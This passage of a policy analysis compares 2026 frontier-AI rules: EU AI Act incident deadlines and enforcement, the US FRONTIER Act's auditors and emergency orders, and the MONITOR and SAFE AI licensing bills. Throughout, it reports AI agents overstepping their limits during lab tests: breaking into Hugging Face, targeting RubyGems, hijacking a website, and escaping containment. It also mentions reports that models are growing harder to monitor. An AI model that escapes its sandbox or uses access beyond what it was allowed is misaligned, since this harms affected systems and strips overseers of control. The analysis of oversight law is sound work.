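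One objection is that a company can choose a lenient threshold, writing "five times" if "twice as many" is inconvenient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes an open letter to EU leaders in which three civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies report about compute use and test results.

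Defenders can answer that nobody yet knows the right limit for most of these risks, and a number in the statute might have been wrong for years. The developer also has to give its reasons to a regulator that can question them. This is an improvement on SB 53, under which a company can comply by keeping weak promises. In Europe, the duty to mitigate systemic risk does not depend on the company's framework, so the Commission could find a framework too lenient, but it would need technical evidence that a stricter limit was necessary.

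### Deadlines for incidents

In July 2025 China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The AI Act requires reports "without undue delay", and the EU's code of practice sets a deadline for each kind of incident.

| What the model has led to | First report due within |
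|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including stolen weights or a cyberattack | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the developer learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved in the incident. The developer must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

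The second row matters most for the break-ins of 2026, because it doesn't require anyone to be hurt. OpenAI notified the AI Office that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, but a California official said the same event fell below the state's threshold. Anthropic identified three break-ins on July 24, so a five-day deadline would have expired on July 29, ten days before California's.

That row comes from the code, however. The act's definition of a serious incident lists death, harm to health, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights, and damage to property or the environment, but not a cybersecurity breach as such. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that future incidents may fall outside the rule.

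Some earlier ones may have done so already. In September, independent researchers revealed that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The company had also not reported the hijacking of a German-language website. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

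Euractiv treated the missing report as a failure to follow EU rules in its headline, but conceded in the article that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported. In 2025, Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* listed the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the code left open. The deadlines are exact, but developers still have to judge which incidents are serious until the Commission or a court rules on a case.

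To encourage companies to report, the Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the firm act legal, compares this to European data-protection law, where notifying the authorities of a breach does not automatically lead to a penalty. The firm adds that it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold.

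### Who signed

The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, cited legal uncertainties and measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as quoted in ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*.

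Meta still has to obey the act. By refusing to sign the voluntary code, it gave up a ready-made way to show compliance, and it has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Its refusal also shows the limits of using a voluntary code to make a statute concrete. In a case against Meta, the Commission would have to show a breach of Article 55 itself, not just that Meta missed the code's five-day deadline, and judges might then have to decide what "undue delay" means.

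Kaplan's objection has some force, since the code contains much that the act doesn't mention, including risk tiers and the five-day deadline. But a company that complains a law is too uncertain can't easily object that a voluntary guide to it is too detailed. If the signatories follow the code without great difficulty, a court may also see it as evidence of what is feasible.

### What the Commission can do to a developer

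Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, sets out the main powers by article. The Commission can:

- demand documents and information (Article 91)
- evaluate a model and obtain the access it needs to do so (Article 92)
- order corrective measures (Article 93)
- impose fines (Article 101)

Corrective measures include removing a model from the market. In September, after the break-ins, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Recalling a model is fairly simple when it runs on the developer's own servers, but an order to the developer cannot bring back copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

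The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes €500 million. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

If a developer ignores a formal request for information, the Commission can issue a second one and then fine the developer for not answering (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

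### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes the supervision before that date as very cooperative. His firm represents AI companies in the EU, so he saw it from their side.

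Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release. The office separately questioned more than 30 companies about copyright.

In October Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests after the break-ins. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Uuk reports that by late November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

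Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly starting that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Lawyers dispute whether the act covers the break-ins at all, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, and any such case would have to settle that question. The act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and both companies were running tests when their agents got out.

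The Commission, however, can reasonably argue that Article 55 covers some events before a model's release. The article applies to systemic risks that stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use, and the reference to development would have little effect if nothing before release counted. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research.

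The answer may also depend on the model. A developer can't easily describe tests of a model it already sells as testing before the model reaches the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) partly answers the question for unreleased models. A model normally counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system to use. The exception for purely internal processes doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. This strengthens the Commission's case for applying the rules to an unreleased model that does a lab's everyday work, but it helps less if the lab was only testing the model.

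### The digital omnibus

While the AI Office was preparing to enforce these rules, the EU was loosening other parts of the act. The "digital omnibus" on AI, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, entered into force as Regulation 2026/1744 on July 27, 2026. It mainly postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Those rules now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

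The omnibus changed very little for frontier models. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the omnibus did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models. However, the omnibus made the AI Office solely responsible for supervising certain AI systems built on general-purpose models, and AI within very large online platforms and search engines, according to the National Law Review.

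### Cost, delay and staff

Companies complain about the cost of this paperwork. Latham & Watkins warned that the code's instructions on compliance and audit structures may conflict with companies' existing ones. The burden is probably modest for a developer that can spend tens of millions of dollars on one training run, especially as most leading labs already publish safety frameworks. It will be greater for the less wealthy companies that cross the fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper.

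The complaint about delay applies more to the law's own timetable than to the release of models, because developers don't have to wait for approval. The act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties on these models began in August 2025, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and few of them will matter by then. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack twelve days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. According to Gao, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post.

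The slow start gave the experts time to write the code and companies time to adapt to it. If the regulator had begun issuing fines in 2024, it would have had only Article 55 to rely on. But AI models changed a great deal in those two years, and the code will need revising faster than the EU usually works.

The most serious practical problem is a shortage of staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026. That is about one person for each of the 33 models that Epoch AI had counted above the threshold by mid-2025, not counting the new duties under the omnibus. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations, and it has named a lead scientific adviser to support them. It has also opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on others' models, which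 may help it focus on the worst cases.

These measures let a small office investigate a few developers thoroughly, but not check every Model Report before the model goes on sale. Each report may be based on weeks of testing by a company with far more computing power than the regulator.

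## The FRONTIER Act: outside audits and emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed federal bill on frontier models in the United States. Under the bill, frontier developers would hire licensed private organizations to do most of the checks on their safety work, which a small government office does in Europe. The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model in an emergency.

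### From a 269-page draft to H.R. 9925

In early June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, began with a 269-page discussion draft, the House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Much of it had little to do with frontier models. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan lists AI scholarships, prizes for labor-market forecasts and a study of liquid cooling in data centers.

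Two more House members from each party supported the draft. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

The sponsors then took comments for seven weeks and turned the frontier provisions into a separate bill, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. They introduced it on July 23 (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The House sent the bill, H.R. 9925, to its Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). One cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing models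 after the Hugging Face break-in (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). On November 19, Trahan released a revision that would keep stronger state laws in force. Congress has passed none of these versions.

The June draft and the July bill differ on most of the points that matter here.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a safety framework | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending |
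| Who must hire an IVO | The same companies | Only those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Office in charge | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Money | $100 million a year for 2027–2029, plus fees | No amount; a fee covers the cost of registration |
| Emergency orders | None in the sponsors' summary | Yes |
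| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| State laws | Displaces laws on AI development for three years | Displaces laws on three subjects, with no end date |

The new office is one of the bill's weaker parts. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill establishes the office in a single line among its definitions. That line provides only that the Commerce Secretary appoints the Under Secretary. Within 180 days, the Under Secretary would have to write rules on safety frameworks, licensing IVOs and which changes to a model count as substantial.

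The July bill can still work without a stated budget, because an instruction to an agency already implies permission to fund the work. Losing the June draft's hiring powers may be a bigger problem. That draft would have let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal federal pay scale allows, and the July bill gives the Under Secretary no such power.

Another critique, *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, calls the whistleblower section the best-thought-out part of the June draft. The July bill still lets any member of the public, including an engineer at a lab, report an incident confidentially, but it would not stop the lab from firing that engineer afterwards.

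### Who would be covered

The House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, sorts developers into three tiers. It counts the revenue and AI spending of each developer and its affiliated companies over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Test | Duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents |
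| Large frontier developer | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire an IVO for continuing assessment |

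Suppose a company has trained a model above the compute threshold, and over the past 36 months it has earned $6 billion and spent $9 billion on AI development. It is a large frontier developer but not a very large one, because a very large developer must pass both financial tests and this company is $1 billion short on spending. It would have to publish a framework and have a yearly audit of whether it follows that framework. It would not need an IVO to judge whether its precautions are adequate, although the June draft would have required one. The bill applies the tests again on the first of each month, so a company whose spending was growing quickly might soon become a very large developer.

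More oddly, the double test would put a company that spent $20 billion on AI and earned $40 million over the same period in the lowest tier, which requires no framework, audit or registration. A lab that kept its best models for its own research might fit this description, and self-improving AI would probably first appear in internal research. A company with $20 billion to spend can afford an auditor, so it doesn't need the revenue test, which presumably protects companies that can't afford compliance. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would cover this company because it counts only spending.

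The definition of an affiliate also needs fixing. It covers companies that control one another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a parent company that owns its AI lab directly, so a technology group could keep its revenue in the parent and its spending in the lab. This is probably a drafting error, and the July text has others, such as references to lettered subsections in a section that numbers its definitions. A committee could easily fix them all.

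The bill would cover more incidents than the state laws, because developers would have to report stolen weights or loss of control of a model even if no one had been killed or injured. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face would very likely have counted as loss of control, though the bill doesn't define the phrase. Anthropic's cases are harder to classify, because a misconfiguration, not the model, had opened the connection to the internet. The 72 hours would start when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

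### Verification, step by step

Under the July bill, an organization that wants to become an IVO applies to the Under Secretary with a plan. The plan sets out the tests and methods the applicant would use, how it would keep them current, how it would handle a developer that falls short, and the qualifications of its staff. The Under Secretary may license the applicant only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate.

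A very large developer must then hire a licensed IVO. The deadline is one year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO with room for a client, or 90 days after the developer reaches the top tier, whichever is later. The developer must give the IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer may impose security rules, but only narrow ones that protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the IVO must describe any material limit in its report.

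That last requirement would have been useful in 2026, when the outside groups that investigated OpenAI's break-in had to accept the company's limits on what they could examine. An IVO could have asked for whatever it reasonably needed, and any refusal would have gone into a report to the government.

After that, a regular cycle begins:

1. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate over a draft that the government never sees.
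2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has done or will do about the recommended corrections.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those steps are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary its response and the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

If new information undermines an earlier finding, the IVO has seven days to submit a supplemental report. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident or to check whether another assessor would reach the same result.

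The IVO measures the developer against "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as precautions good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. The standard therefore allows more risk when a model is more useful. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 10,000 people, the expected toll is one death a year, and a model that medical researchers expect to save 100 lives a year would pass easily. If the chance is instead 1 in 50, the expected toll is 200 deaths a year and the same model fails. Nobody has a record of past AI disasters from which to calculate such a chance, so two competent IVOs could disagree about the same model.

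The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that the bill leaves this weighing of costs and benefits to developers, who have strong reasons to release their models. An IVO would review the developer's work, but the list of violations that carry a fine supports ARI's objection. A very large developer can be liable for up to $1 million a day if it fails to hire an IVO, denies it access, fails to give a required response or misrepresents its plans. No provision makes it liable for failing to reach acceptable levels. After a bad report, the developer must describe what it intends to do, but the text does not clearly oblige it to act.

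The Under Secretary might be able to close this gap, because the rules on IVOs must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action". However, that phrase appears in a passage about licensing and may refer only to the IVOs. Publicity would also put some pressure on a developer, since investors and customers could read the redacted report.

The Act reserves its stronger response for the worst cases. If an IVO determines that a model falls short in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. That period starts only when the IVO reaches its conclusion, so an IVO that delays its conclusion for three weeks has not missed the deadline. The Secretary must then consider an emergency order but does not have to issue one.

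### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

Companies would choose their own IVOs and normally pay them. Finance has long used this arrangement, and much of its experience has been discouraging. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million from selling it other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2002 Congress created a board to inspect auditors and barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to its independent directors, but companies still pay their auditors.

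Competition can make the problem worse, as it did in credit rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into securities could hire whichever agency offered the best rating. The agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed.

The most direct evidence comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired the auditors who measured their emissions. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors at random to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories polluted less.

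The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. It also concerned smoke, which a second inspector can measure again. An IVO's judgment about catastrophic risk is much harder to check, which probably makes it easier for an auditor to be lenient.

The July bill adopts some of these lessons. In the annual audit of a large developer, the auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. IVOs would have to disclose their funding sources, and the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on whether they were independent in practice. The power to order a repeat assessment resembles the second measurements in Gujarat. The bill doesn't assign IVOs to developers, pay them from a common fund or require developers to switch IVOs after some years. It leaves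 most conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's rules, which could add a ban on consulting work.

Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, thinks licensing would keep verifiers rigorous enough, because they would compete to improve their methods and the government could revoke a license when a verifier's work failed in practice. The bill requires revocation if models that an IVO has verified turn out not to reach acceptable levels, unless the IVO had found the fault and recommended an adequate remedy. This exception gives IVOs a strong reason to document the faults they find.

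But revocation mostly works after something has gone wrong, and the bill weakens the other deterrent, the threat of lawsuits. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Immunity may be necessary to persuade anyone to enter the business, since no small firm could pay for a multibillion-dollar disaster.

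Another difficulty is that IVOs would have few clients, because only a handful of US companies are at the frontier and some of them might not reach the top tier. Arthur Andersen had thousands of clients and still gave in to Enron. An IVO with two clients would lose half its business if one left, and both clients would know this. Paying IVOs from a central fund and assigning them to companies would be a modest change to the bill and would address the problem better than any disclosure rule.

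### How an emergency order would work

Section 8 of the House text from July lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model. To do so, the Secretary must find in writing that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" and give the factual basis. An order could be narrow, for instance forbidding hacking tests on any machine connected to the internet while allowing everything else.

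The process starts with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too pressing. If the developer contests the order and both sides use all the time they have, it goes like this:

- Day 0: the Secretary serves the provisional order.
- Day 10: the developer's time to request an expedited hearing runs out.
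- Day 40: the Secretary must have held the hearing and decided. The burden is on the Secretary to show adequate evidence for the order.
- Day 45: the provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it.
- Day 135: a final order issued on day 45 lapses, unless the Secretary makes a new finding and renews it for up to 90 days more.

The Secretary can't issue a final order while a hearing is pending, which leaves five days between the decision and the expiry of the provisional order. If the developer asked for a hearing immediately, the department would have at most seven. A final order requires a provisional order still in effect, so the department can't issue one if it misses that window. The Secretary also can't issue a second provisional order against the same activity without materially different facts. A clerical delay could therefore end the restrictions on a model that the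 government considered an imminent danger. The deadlines protect companies from indefinite temporary orders, but a short automatic extension after a hearing would do so with less risk.

In the first weeks, while an order was provisional, courts could block it only on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. Once the order was final, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, DC, which would have to set a schedule within ten days. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court decided otherwise. The court could overturn it only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, and the losing side could appeal.

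Anyone who violated an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day. A company with $60 billion in yearly revenue, or about $164 million a day, might be able to bear that. People who willfully defied an order could also face criminal penalties, including up to ten years in prison, which would be harder to treat as a cost of business.

An order would also cover modified versions of the model and any models a developer later trains largely on its outputs. This would stop a company from getting around a suspension by distilling the model into a smaller one. An order would do little about published weights, because it would not bind someone who had already downloaded the model and was not working with the developer.

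The trigger for an emergency order is less clear than the procedure. The bill defines "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of very large harm. The risk therefore has to be present or impending, but the harm could be years away, whereas most readers would take the phrase to mean that a catastrophe is about to happen. A determined Secretary could use this definition to act against almost any model with dangerous abilities, though a developer would reply that this makes the word "imminent" meaningless. For example, the Hugging Face attack did little damage, but a Secretary could reasonably treat it as evidence of a present risk.

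### The kill switch bill and Anthropic's draft

News of the break-in also prompted a rival proposal, a "kill switch" bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that would authorize the government to shut down or restrict risky models. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on the bill the day Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act. The bill gives the power to the Department of Homeland Security rather than Commerce, and it requires developers to build a way to shut a model down. The FRONTIER Act has no such requirement. It assumes that a company ordered to stop a model can do so, which is a weak assumption if copies of the model are running on other people's computers.

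As written, the two bills would conflict, though they could complement each other. The July FRONTIER Act makes its procedure the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, may restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could authorize such a restriction only if it expressly referred to that section of the act. If Congress passed both bills without adding that reference, a developer could challenge a Homeland Security shutdown in court.

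If President Trump is right that the government already has great power over AI companies, the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause would also replace some of that power with a slower process that has deadlines and hearings. This would protect a lab from an official who dislikes it and calls its model dangerous, but it would also stop officials from improvising in a real emergency that the section covers poorly.

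Anthropic has its own draft bill, which became public through press reports in October 2026. Critics said it would make it harder for the government to intervene. The FRONTIER Act provides a basis for judging that claim because it specifies how much harm must be at stake, how close the danger must be, who has to prove it, and what happens while a court decides. A draft that required more proof on any of these points would make intervention harder than the FRONTIER Act would. Whether it would also make intervention harder than under present law is less clear, since no federal statute gives an official a shutdown power designed for AI.

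A high bar for evidence can be defended, because businesses and hospitals may depend on a leading model, and a mistaken suspension could hurt many people besides its developer. But evidence about a new kind of danger is usually limited when it is most useful. Companies that would be subject to these orders also have an obvious interest in how much evidence an official needs.

### Preemption

The dispute over state laws began before either version of the bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the administration also wanted Congress to set a single national standard.

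The June draft would have displaced every state or local law that specifically targets the development of AI models, for three years. It spared laws of general application and rules on how people use AI. The July bill would displace state law on only three subjects, all related to severe risk: developer disclosures, outside audits, and incident reports. States could still protect children, for example, or decide which AI systems their agencies buy. The consumer group Public Knowledge endorsed the bill after the sponsors narrowed this clause, according to Capitol Releases. State attorneys general could also choose to receive developers' reports and sue for the federal penalties, which accumulate daily.

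Supporters of preemption have a reasonable argument. A developer sells the same model in all fifty states, and its engineers gain nothing from filing three versions of one incident report. Federal officials are also better placed to deal with national security. The argument is weaker now than when people expected the states to diverge, because California, New York and Illinois now have very similar laws. Those laws may still diverge if California adopts the tougher rules that its agencies recommended in November.

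Critics mostly object to the July clause's permanence and timing. ARI points out that it never expires, unlike the June clause. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on AI auditing, called the July bill the strongest federal proposal to date. But it wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready, according to its statement on Capitol Releases.

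If the July bill became law on January 1, 2027, for example, it could displace the New York and Illinois laws on the day they took effect. The Commerce Department would have until June 30 to open a channel for incident reports. Developers would not have to publish their frameworks until January 2028. If the department licensed the first IVO in September 2027, developers would have until September 2028 to hire one. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* adds that courts might strike down parts of the federal law after it had already displaced the state ones.

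The July clause blocks state laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and California could argue that the duties its law has imposed since January 2026 are not new. The sponsors plainly intend the clause to block that law, because the summary from Rep. Trahan's office lists it as a target, along with the New York and Illinois laws.

The part on incident reports also covers any "AI model", not just frontier models. So a state couldn't require reports about a highly capable model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and the federal bill wouldn't require them either. The Under Secretary may raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so this gap could only grow.

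Even some of the strictest state ideas might survive. The June draft would have blocked California's proposed cap on the computing power that labs devote to self-improving AI, as a law on AI development. The July text seems to leave the cap alone because it isn't a rule on disclosure, audits or incident reports, although a court might still find that the cap conflicts with federal law in some other way.

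Trahan's November revision moves much further toward the states by keeping their stronger laws and making the federal rules a minimum. Officials and courts would then have to decide which laws are stronger, which isn't always obvious. For example, California's definition of a reportable incident is narrower than the July bill's, but California protects some whistleblowers and the July bill protects none. Comparing the laws provision by provision would preserve the best of each, but it would also bring back some of the variation between states that preemption was supposed to remove. Relief from that variation was the main thing the bill offered developers in return for its new duties.

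## The MONITOR and SAFE AI bills: federal approval before release

Two texts from December 2026 would give federal officials some version of licensing power, which is the power to decide on a model before its release. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act instead stops a model after an official finds it dangerous. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced one of the texts, the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published the other, a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act.

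### Licensing proposals since 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman proposed to a Senate subcommittee a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability, though he gave no figure for the threshold. The agency could take the license away from a company that broke its safety standards. Altman also wanted audits by independent experts and tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model copying itself onto other computers.

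Two months later Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors, some of them at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published *Frontier AI Regulation*, one of the five proposals that CSET later compared. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers can't reliably prevent misuse of a model already in use, and that such abilities spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and some way of making companies comply. They considered a supervisor with enforcement powers and a licensing regime, but didn't choose between them or name an agency.

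Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who had heard Altman testify, published a short framework that September. It proposed that an independent body license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To keep a license, a company would need programs for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting incidents. The framework did not define "sophisticated". It also did not specify which test results would be good enough, how long a licensing decision could take or what the penalty would be for an unlicensed release.

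Licensing then lost support. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts OpenAI's open support for it in 2023 with a later federal government that worried about overregulation and opposed state rules on frontier AI. By October 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic was asking Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and publish risk plans before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Companies would have to inform the government but would not need its approval.

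Hawley and Blumenthal also moved to a slower plan. They had proposed a license in 2023 without knowing what the test should be, and their AI Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would have the Energy Department look for one first. Developers would have to take part in the department's tests before deployment, but would not have to pass them. According to the bill's text on congress.wiki, the department's plan for permanent oversight must cover "certification procedures, licensing requirements" and oversight structures, and include an analysis of tests for behaviors such as self-replication, scheming and automated AI development.

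### The MONITOR Act

Schiff introduced his bill on December 3, 2026. According to his office's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, the bill would regulate the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. In a September newsletter, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of placing "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and argued that only legislation could make every company accept them.

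Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the bill would create a full licensing regime. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run a system of evaluations for advanced models, and developers would need approval before releasing one. IVOs would do the testing, as under the FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues add that this would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law.

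If an IVO found that a new model's safeguards against weapons misuse were weak, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the developer keep selling the model unless the Commerce Secretary issued an emergency order. Under a licensing regime, the developer couldn't sell the model until the regulator was satisfied, so delay would hurt the developer rather than the public.

A favorable IVO report would also matter more under MONITOR than under the FRONTIER Act, because it would help a developer gain access to the market rather than just improve its reputation. If developers chose and paid their own IVOs, they would therefore have more reason to look for a lenient one.

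Hashim and colleagues' summary covers who tests a model and who must approve it, but not the standard for approval, the time limit or the consequences of a refusal. Those terms largely determine how strict a license is. A regulator that must approve a model unless it is proven dangerous has far less power than one that can withhold approval until the model is proven safe. After a refusal, a developer might be able to fix the fault and reapply the next week, or might have to restart the process.

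The time limit for review matters most when the regulator misses it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, examined a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and if it ran out of time, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute concluded that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

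American drug law once had the same default. Under a 1938 statute, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety evidence was poor, and she kept the drug off the market by repeatedly declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. Doctors in Europe then discovered that thalidomide caused severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress changed the default, so a new drug now stays off the market until the FDA approves it, even if the agency misses its deadline.

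A release license also does nothing about models a company keeps for itself. The break-ins of 2026 mostly happened during companies' own tests. A strict release license could even encourage a lab to hold back its best model and use it privately for research, which requires no approval.

### The SAFE AI Act

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would reach further inside the companies. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Utah Republican, published an outline on November 19 and draft text on December 2. They have not formally introduced it, and Beyer, one of the sponsors, said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that they were still seeking comments from experts and the relevant committees.

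Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the current bills. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test each model before the company deployed it, whether to the public or only to its own staff. Models would have to meet government safety standards. The Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and would have emergency powers to halt one. Jacobs says the emergency powers are aimed at models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The draft includes civil penalties and liability for unintended harm that models cause to third parties.

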